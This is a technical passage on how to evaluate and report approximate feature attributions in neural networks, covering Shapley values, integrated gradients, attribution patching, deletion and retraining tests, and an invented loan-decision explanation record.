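Two methods can rank features differently because one is inaccurate or because they estimate different quantities. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes in the related field of training-data attribution. The same distinction applies to feature attribution, but the study's numbers do not carry over, because it ranks training examples by their influence on a model's behaviour rather than input features by their contribution to an output.

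Li and colleagues call a difference in the question a specification mismatch. To measure its effect without approximation error, they used a simple clothing-image classifier for which they could compute influence very accurately. They changed one part of the question at a time and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and $-1$ for opposite ones.

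| Two questions about a training example's influence | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Effect on the loss, or on the correct class's lead over its strongest rival | 0.747 |
| Effect on the loss, or on the correct class's logit | 0.408 |
| Effect of removing the example, or of giving it much more weight | 0.771 |
| Effect of one training step, or of letting the model settle again | 0.043 |

The last two rankings are almost unrelated, although neither has meaningful approximation error. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues checked a linear approximation against the accurate answer to the same question. Agreement fell as the change to the model grew, except for the logit, which is a linear function of this model's parameters. They found similar patterns with a small convolutional network.

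Feature rankings also depend on the question being asked. The small network's two features swap places when the reference input changes from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, even though both rankings are exact. An exact ranking can also fail to measure what the user wants to know, as when exact Shapley values put logically irrelevant features first. A method can therefore be faulted for disagreeing with an exact result only if both explain the same output, use the same reference and remove features in the same way.

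Li and colleagues prove that their exact rankings stay the same if one replaces the measured behaviour with any increasing function of it. The same reasoning applies to leave-one-out for features. In a two-class classifier, for example, the probability rises with the logit, so leave-one-out ranks the features in the same order whether it measures the logit or the probability.

Shapley rankings lack this protection because they average over many subsets. With three features, the margin between the first two is the average of $v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$ and $v(\{1,3\}) - v(\{2,3\})$. If these four outputs are 2, 0, 5 and 6, in that order, the margin is $(2 - 1)/2 = 0.5$ and feature 1 ranks above feature 2. Squaring the outputs preserves their order, but the margin becomes $(4 - 11)/2 = -3.5$ and feature 2 ranks above feature 1.

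### Comparisons with exact rankings

Few studies compare approximate rankings with exact ones, and most of those measure sampling error. *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (2026) explains a system that makes forecasts and bases decisions on them. The system has eight groups of features, so evaluating all 256 subsets of them gives exact Shapley values. Estimates from 16 sampled orders had a Kendall's tau of 0.929 with the exact ranking, which corresponds to one reversed pair out of 28, and ranked the correct group first 96% of the time.

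The ranking became accurate before the values did. At a tau of about 0.966, the average error was still 22 to 24% on the study's normalised scale. This is encouraging for people who need only the order, but these rankings are global, so they average over many cases. Noise has less chance to cancel when features are ranked for a single prediction.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) provides the most direct comparison for methods with a fixed bias. It trained a network to predict the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. For 100 patients' records, it computed exact Shapley values with a zero reference, which took 262,144 model runs per record. It then measured each method's error and rank correlation against the exact values.

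The paper's own method, DASP, came closer to the exact Shapley values than integrated gradients, leave-one-out and DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from the reference input back through the layers. DASP replaces each hidden value with its average and spread over random subsets of the features, then passes these through the network. Sampling eventually did better than DASP but needed many more runs. The paper plots the rank correlations but doesn't list them, so it is hard to tell how often the fast methods ranked the wrong feature first. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out fell short partly because neither is designed to compute Shapley values.

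*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that DeepLIFT satisfies completeness by preserving the correct total at every layer, but that its layer-by-layer approximations give biased estimates of the Shapley values. Averaging more runs would not remove this bias.

Other studies come close to the missing comparison without making it:

- *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) reports rank correlations with long KernelSHAP runs on 25 datasets, but for models trained to output Shapley values, not for unmodified ones.
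- *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compares approximate methods with each other. Two Shapley estimators agreed almost perfectly on most tasks, with similarities of 0.91 to 1.00 on three of them. This suggests that their sampling error was small there, but two methods that share a bias would agree just as well.
- *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests the effect of freezing on a ranking of attention heads, which are components of the language model GPT-2 small. The aim was to find the heads that take over when others are disabled. Freezing the normalization scales raised the chance of ranking a documented backup above another head from 94.1% to 98.3%. Here freezing helped, but the standard was a list of known backups and the ranking did not concern input features.
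- You, Zeng and colleagues compared relevance propagation with leave-one-out, which one can compute exactly. The correlation never exceeded 0.52, but leave-one-out answers a different question from the one that relevance propagation addresses.

Studies of frozen nonlinearities and leftover terms mostly do not report whether features are ranked in the right order. Golden measured how exactly the frozen parts add up to the output, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues plotted the sums of the attributions, and Modarressi and colleagues deleted the top-ranked tokens. A deletion test depends on the ranking, but a good score does not show how many pairs of features are in the right order. There is therefore no established figure for how often freezing attention weights, or dividing a bias among the features, changes the top feature in an ordinary transformer's explanation.

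### An experiment to measure the missing error

The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. It needs inputs with few enough features to calculate exact Shapley values. One could use a text classifier such as BERT and divide each sentence into 12 words or phrases. Each sentence then has 4,096 subsets, and the mask token can replace the words or phrases left out.

To isolate the effect of freezing, one could compute exact Shapley values for several versions of the same model:

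1. Record the attention weights, normalization scales and activation slopes on the full sentence, and reuse them for every subset. With all of these frozen, the model is linear apart from a constant, so its exact Shapley values equal the frozen attributions measured from the same reference.
2. Let one of the three kinds of quantity vary again while the other two stay frozen, and compute the exact values for each of these three versions.
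3. Let everything vary, which gives the exact values for the unmodified model.

Comparing the versions would show which frozen quantity changes the order. *Conditional Co-Ablation* already uses this kind of replay for normalization layers. For 200 sentences, the five versions need about 4.1 million model runs, while the exact values in the 2019 study needed 26 million runs of a much smaller network. To test the leftovers, one could divide the bias among the frozen attributions equally, in proportion or layer by layer, then compare each resulting order with the exact one.

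The most useful result would be the share of reversed pairs at each size of the true margin, for both signed values and magnitudes. The experiment should also report how often the top feature and the top three are correct, and the largest error for each sentence. Comparing these results with the completeness gap would show whether the gap is a useful warning of reversals. Comparing the fast methods with Shapley values sampled using the same number of model runs would show whether the fast methods are more accurate despite their bias.

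If reversals became rare above a certain margin, users of similar models could treat that margin as a working threshold, though not as a guarantee. If features separated by wide margins still switched order, as in the RMSNorm example, a frozen decomposition would need a separate check before anyone relied on its ranking. Results for 12 phrases might not hold for prompts with thousands of tokens, where exact Shapley values are impractical to compute and features next to each other in the ranking are likely to have much closer scores.

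## Deciding what an approximate explanation can be used for

How much error is acceptable in an attribution depends on how it will be used, and above all on whether someone will test it by rerunning the model before acting on it. A wrong attribution does little harm if someone runs that test, but more if it goes straight into a letter to a loan applicant.

| Use | Tolerates error? | Evidence it needs |
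|---|---|---|
| Choosing features or components to test | Yes | A ranking that beats a random one, and a test of each item chosen |
| Finding a gross fault, such as reliance on a watermark | Yes | The same pattern on many inputs, and reruns with the suspect feature covered |
| Comparing large groups of features | Often | Errors that cancel within each group, or reruns with whole groups masked |
| Stating exact shares | No | A stated output, reference and value function, and a bound on each share's error |
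| Ordering close competitors | No | A margin above twice the error bound, or a rank test |
| Claiming that a feature had no effect | No | Reruns with the feature changed, alone and together with others |
| Giving a person the decisive reason for a decision | No | Reruns that show which change reverses the decision |

### Uses that tolerate error

Suppose a network that recognises horses relies on a photographer's watermark in the corner of many training pictures. An attribution map that assigns most of the attribution to that corner exposes the problem even if every value is off by a third. The developer can then cover the watermark, or paste it onto pictures without horses, and check whether the network's prediction changes.

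An attribution map that shows no sign of a fault doesn't prove the model is free of it, because the method may have missed it. Sarpong and Commey describe a way to test text classifiers for such misses. Researchers plant a known shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always appears with one label, and confirm that the trained model uses it. Then they check whether the attribution method ranks that word near the top.

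Comparing large groups of features is safer than comparing single features if the errors are independent. Suppose each of 100 features has an attribution of 0.5 and a typical error of 0.1, or 20%. Their sum is 50 with a typical error of 1, or 2%. If all the features shared the same error of 0.1, the sum would be off by 10, which is still 20%.

A shared error can badly distort a comparison of groups. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model that answers questions about images correctly counts two dogs. Two existing attribution methods ranked option letters and punctuation high but put no part of the image among the top ten tokens. Adding up those scores would suggest that the model had hardly used the picture.

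Yuan and colleagues measure the two groups directly instead. They mask the image, the text or both, and record how far the log-probability of the model's response falls. If the drops are $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$, the exact Shapley value of the image is

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2} \bigl( D_I + D_{IT} - D_T \bigr).$$

If masking the image causes a drop of 2, masking the text a drop of 5, and masking both a drop of 6, the image gets 1.5 and the text 4.5, so the image accounts for a quarter of the total. This calculation takes only four runs of the model, including one with nothing masked, so there is little reason to estimate the comparison from token scores.

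### Uses that need direct evidence

An attribution of zero is weak evidence that a feature had no effect. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero reference. Integrated gradients and the exact Shapley value both assign zero to each feature, and the completeness gap is also zero. Yet setting either feature to zero raises the output from 0 to 1.

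Sarpong and Commey list another misreading found in published papers, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. The impossibility theorems rule this out as a general reading, even for exact values. The remaining way to find the effect of such a change is to change the input and rerun the model.

Attributions can still help to find the right change. Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, does this for neural networks that plan delivery routes, choosing one stop at a time. Let $\Delta$ be the lead of the chosen stop over the best alternative, measured in logits. For an input $x_c$, such as the vehicle's capacity or the end of a customer's time window, the estimated change needed to close the lead is

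$$\delta_c = \frac{\Delta}{\left| \partial \Delta / \partial x_c \right|}.$$

If the lead is 2 and falls by 0.5 for each extra unit of capacity, the estimate is 4 extra units. The search discards changes that are impossible, too large or in the wrong direction. It then applies up to three of the smallest remaining changes, each with a 5% margin, and reruns the decision.

At 32 to 49% of steps, depending on the network, the search found a change that switched the decision or made a forbidden stop permissible. A larger search might have found small changes that worked at other steps too. Each change the search did find had that effect on the model, even if the gradient that suggested it was rough. A bank could use the same search to look for the smallest change that would turn a refusal into an approval.

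### Shortlisting with attribution patching

Researchers who study the inside of language models use the same division of labour on a larger scale to find which components, such as attention heads or single neurons, produce a given behaviour. Activation patching tests each component by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt and rerunning the rest of the model. This takes one run per component, which is practical for the 157 attention heads and larger blocks of GPT-2 small but much less so for the more than 450,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

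Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, so that researchers need to replace only the most promising components. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the respect of interest. One might be "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the answer is Anna. The other has Anna giving the drink, so the answer is Tom.
2. Choose a score $m$, such as the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom".
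3. Run the model on both prompts and store each component's output, $h_c$ on the original prompt and $h'_c$ on the altered one.
4. Run one backward pass on the original prompt to get the derivative of $m$ with respect to every $h_c$.
5. Estimate the effect of each replacement as $(h'_c - h_c)^\top \, \partial m / \partial h_c$ and rank the components by the size of the estimate.
6. Replace each of the top components in turn, rerun the model and record the actual change in $m$.
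7. Do the same for a random sample of the components that did not make the list.
8. Replace the confirmed components together, because their joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

Step 6 removes false positives, so a component with a large estimate but no real effect wastes only one run. False negatives are the main danger, because nobody tests a component that ranks too low.

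*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies saturation in attention as one of two main causes of the method's false negatives. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the raw score of the first is 6 higher, which gives it a weight of 0.998. If the replacement changes this difference to $-2$, the weight falls to 0.12. The gradient at the original point is close to zero, so it predicts a fall only to 0.98.

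The other cause is cancellation, which can happen when a component affects the score both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. If the true effects are $3$ and $-2$, the total is $1$. But if the gradient overstates the second as $-2.9$, the estimated total is $0.1$, and the component drops far down the list even though the estimate for each path was reasonable.

The corrected method, AtP\*, addresses each problem. It recomputes the attention weights after a replacement instead of estimating them from the gradient. It also repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. Two effects that cancel in the full calculation seldom cancel in all of these partial ones. The repeats add roughly one backward pass per layer.

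*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in step 5 with the coefficients of layer-wise relevance propagation. It still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. For the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, the estimates from attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the effects of actual replacement, while those from relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956. An attribution patching shortlist for these blocks would have been little better than a random draw.

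The random sample in step 7 puts an upper bound on how many important components the shortlist missed. If 60 randomly chosen components all have small effects, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the untested ones have large effects. With 450,000 neurons, though, 5% is 22,500, so ruling out a few important ones takes a much larger sample.

### The choice of replacement

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of ranking a language model's components. They kept the top-ranked components, replaced the outputs of all the others with their outputs on a different prompt, and checked whether the model still preferred the original answer. They varied how many components they kept and combined the results into one score, which is high if a small set is enough to preserve that preference.

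In ranking neurons on eight tasks, the one-gradient estimate from step 5 scored between 0.27 and 0.63, integrated gradients scored between 0.49 and 0.69, and a random ranking scored 0.02 or 0.03. So even the estimate that takes the least compute is far better than chance for drawing up a shortlist. For larger components, the weaker gradient methods ranked feed-forward blocks differently from the stronger ones but ranked attention heads similarly, which fits the result for GPT-2 Large.

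Their own method learns the ranking. At each training step, it picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components, shifts the outputs of the rest towards their values on the other prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. It leads a public benchmark for this task with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But it learns one ranking for a whole dataset, so it does not explain individual outputs.

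Arora and colleagues then repeated the comparison with zeros in place of the outputs from the other prompt. The gradient methods that had done well lost much of their advantage, and AttnLRP did much better than expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples random points along the path. A shortlist that is good for zeroing components can therefore be poor for replacing them with other plausible values, and vice versa. The estimate in step 5 and the intervention in step 6 should both use the replacement the user cares about.

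Replacing components one at a time can also miss a component's role. Earlier research had linked one attention head in GPT-2 small to the task with the two names. Matryoshka Attribution and AttnLRP ranked this head high, but integrated gradients and actual replacement ranked it among the lowest. Other heads may take over when this one is replaced, in which case only replacing them together would reveal its role.

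### Deletion and insertion curves

Testing each component of every explanation is often too slow, so researchers use summary checks of the whole ranking, such as the deletion and insertion scores already used to compare reference inputs. Deletion removes features and insertion restores them, starting with the highest-ranked. Each score is the area under the curve of the model's output as the features change.

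Both curves depend only on the order of the features. Attributions of $(4, 3, 1)$ and $(400, 3, 1)$ produce identical curves, so a good score is not evidence that the shares are right.

Yuan and colleagues used these curves to test whether attributions should follow a model's written reasoning. In one example, the image patch showing an officer's cap was key evidence, but it affected the answer mainly through words in the model's reasoning, such as "badge". Direct attribution to the answer ranked this patch 164th of 176. Following the strongest chain of attributions raised it to 51st, and adding up all the chains raised it to 2nd. Many weak chains can add up to more than a direct link. If the direct score is 0.1 and five words each pass on another 0.2, the total is 1.1.

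Across six sets of visual questions, the method improved the average insertion score by 7.1% over seven other methods and lowered the deletion score by 18.0%. Without the indirect chains, the insertion score for image and text together fell from 0.610 to 0.470. One step of the method gives it an advantage in this test, because the step rescales the image and text scores by the same kind of likelihood drop that the test measures. But the score was still 0.602 without that step, so the step explains only a small part of the lead.

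A deletion curve can fall steeply because of distribution shift. The classifier was not trained on photographs with half their pixels blacked out, so its confidence may drop because the image is unlike its training data rather than because the evidence is gone. Comparing the curve with one for pixels deleted in random order only partly corrects for this, because deleting scattered pixels distorts an image differently from deleting one solid region.

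### Evaluation by retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called remove and retrain (ROAR). It removes the top-ranked features from every training image, trains a new network on the damaged images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is familiar with damaged images, low accuracy should mean that the important evidence is gone. Many popular attribution methods did no better than removing features at random.

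Cai and colleagues found the same on three small image classifiers and traced much of the problem to negative attributions. Suppose wheels are stronger evidence for "car" than for "truck". In a picture of a truck, wheels then count against the label and get a negative attribution, so removing the features with the highest attributions leaves them in place. In pictures of cars, wheels get a high attribution and are removed. Wheels then occur only in pictures of trucks, so the new network can recognise a truck by its wheels alone, although they were only weak evidence before the removal. This can happen even if the explanation is correct.

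In one example, removing the features with the largest absolute attributions, including strongly negative ones, brought accuracy 6% below the level for random removal. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest, and see how well the network can still learn. Instead of fully retraining the network, they briefly adjust its last layer. Using 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes makes this about 100 times faster.

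With these changes, integrated gradients came first on all three small classifiers. Cai and colleagues take this as support for the new test because theory led them to expect that order. That reasoning is circular if the test is meant to judge integrated gradients. However, they did not expect integrated gradients to be almost indistinguishable from random on Swin, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They suggest that the gradient is nearly flat along much of the line, or that the effects of interacting features cancel, as in $(x_1 - x_2)^2$.

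Passing a retraining test shows that the chosen features contain useful information about the label, but not that the original network used them, because the new network may have learned to rely on something the original ignored. Adjusting only the last layer reduces this problem. The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the label, since the method chose them based on a particular label.

### Removing the leading features and randomizing the weights

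The simplest check on one explanation is to change its top-ranked feature and rerun the model. Afifi did this for six route planners and three attribution methods. With the plain gradient, disturbing the top-ranked stop changed the planner's decision at 46 to 52% of steps. If the decision changes, that stop mattered, but another stop may have mattered more, so one should also disturb some lower-ranked stops for comparison.

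A randomized-weight test shows whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. The tester replaces the trained weights with random numbers and computes the attribution map again. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the input or the architecture rather than what the model learned. Guided backpropagation, once a popular way to draw such maps for image classifiers, failed this test. In a related test, the tester trains a model on shuffled labels and checks whether its map differs from the original model's.

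Sarpong and Commey call these tests necessary but not sufficient. A method that passes would still pass with the sign of every attribution reversed, because its maps would change just as much.

Afifi used a variant that compares how often disturbing the top stop changes the decision of a trained planner and of a random one. For one graph-based design, the decision changed 49% of the time when the planner was trained and 12% when it was random. For a planner with an ordinary attention encoder, the rates were 47% and 27%. Afifi concludes that part of the second planner's explanation comes from its architecture. Another possible reason for the 27% rate is that a random planner has almost no preference between stops, so any disturbance can change its choice.

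### Agreement between methods

The three methods in Afifi's study were almost equally good at finding stops that changed the decision, with average success rates that differed by less than 0.02. But for the planner with the attention encoder, they credited different inputs. The gradient assigned about 60% of the credit to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients assigned the largest share, over 40%, to time windows. DeepLIFT assigned its largest share to the planner's running state, such as the remaining capacity.

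Equal success in this test can't settle the disagreement, because the test disturbs each stop's location, demand and time window together and would give the same result whichever of these mattered. To choose between the accounts, one would have to change all the time windows and all the demands separately and see which change affects more decisions.

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend checking that both methods answer the same question, and then measuring each one's approximation error against a run with a higher budget, before treating a disagreement as a sign of error.

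Two methods can also agree because they share a weakness. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, both query the model on unnatural inputs, and researchers have built models that discriminate on real cases but show no bias on such inputs. Both methods then give explanations that don't show the discrimination. An auditor who suspects deliberate concealment should test the model with changes that keep the input realistic.

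### Evidence from a different model

A method's good record on one architecture is weak evidence that it will work well on another. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers with the same 1,000 pictures. They ranked the methods by how often the highest-rated pixel fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between two classifiers' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between an ordinary convolutional network and a transformer called EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17.

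Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network, can perform much worse on one model than on another. It hit the box on 98% of pictures for the convolutional network but only 55% for EfficientViT-B2. The boxes are large, so a random pixel hits the box about 60% of the time.

On another transformer, Swin-B, the generous boxes also gave Grad-CAM a misleadingly high score. It scored a perfect 1.00 with the boxes, but only 0.51 when Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of the map lay within the object's exact outline. No method exceeded 0.60 on any classifier by this stricter measure. Even a perfect score on it would show only that the map matches what a person would point to. If the network relies on a watermark outside the object, a correct map should highlight the watermark.

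They also tried a measure like Kavak and Wachinger's, the correlation between attributions and output changes across random groups of pixels. The average correlations all lay between $-0.072$ and $0.085$, and a statistical test could not distinguish the methods ($p = 0.57$). The set-up may partly explain this. Each group contained less than half a percent of the pixels, so the outputs may barely have changed. They also took absolute values before computing the correlation, which made evidence against a class look like evidence for it. Even so, a user who adopted these settings could not use the results to choose a method.

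The classifiers also differed in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the study cannot isolate the effect of architecture. Whatever the cause, someone choosing a method has to run the checks on the model that needs explaining.

Even retraining the same design can change the explanation. Afifi trained four copies of each planner from different random starting points, and their explanations agreed on the top-ranked stop only about half the time. Because the copies are different models, their explanations can differ without either being wrong, but an explanation of one copy can't be assumed to apply to the others.

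### A record to attach to an explanation

Readers can judge an attribution only if they know how it was produced, so Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist. The checklist is based on five choices that determine what an attribution means: the value function, the reference, the path, the distribution of any perturbations, and the rule for passing credit through a network. They also recommend using several evaluation measures and reporting any disagreements between them.

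The record below adapts this to a single approximate explanation and adds the leftover, the error estimates and the results of direct tests. In this invented case, a bank's neural network has declined a loan application, and the bank wants to explain the decision without changing the network.

| Item | Entry (invented case) |
|---|---|
| Output explained | Approval logit of −1.30; the model approves at 0 or above |
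| Features | 60 columns, with one attribution each |
| Method | Integrated gradients along a straight line; nothing frozen |
| Reference | Column medians of approved applicants |
| Leftover | Reference term of 0.90, assigned to no feature |
| Budget | 200 points, repeated with 400 |
| Completeness gap | Attributions sum to −2.17; the correct total is −2.20; the gap is 0.03 |
| Largest attributions | Debt ratio −0.90, missed payments −0.84, income −0.33; the other 57 columns sum to −0.10 |
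| Rank stability | No attribution moved by more than 0.01 with 400 points; a borderline applicant as the reference puts missed payments first |
| Second method | Sampled Shapley values with the same output and reference: same top three, but missed payments first |
| Randomized weights | Average rank correlation of 0.04 with the attributions of 20 random copies |
| Intervention results | Each column set to its reference value in turn (60 runs): missed payments raises the logit to 0.05, debt ratio to −0.50 and income to −1.02; no other column changes it by more than 0.15 |
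| Supported claims | These three columns lowered the score most, compared with the reference; with no missed payments and everything else unchanged, the model would have approved |
| Unsupported claims | The exact share of any column; the order of the top two; that the other 57 columns had no effect |

If the bank had relied on the attributions alone, it would have named the debt ratio as the main reason for the refusal. But changing the debt ratio to the typical level of approved applicants would not have changed the decision, while a clean payment record would have. The 60 extra runs needed to find this out took less computation than the 200 gradients used for the attributions.
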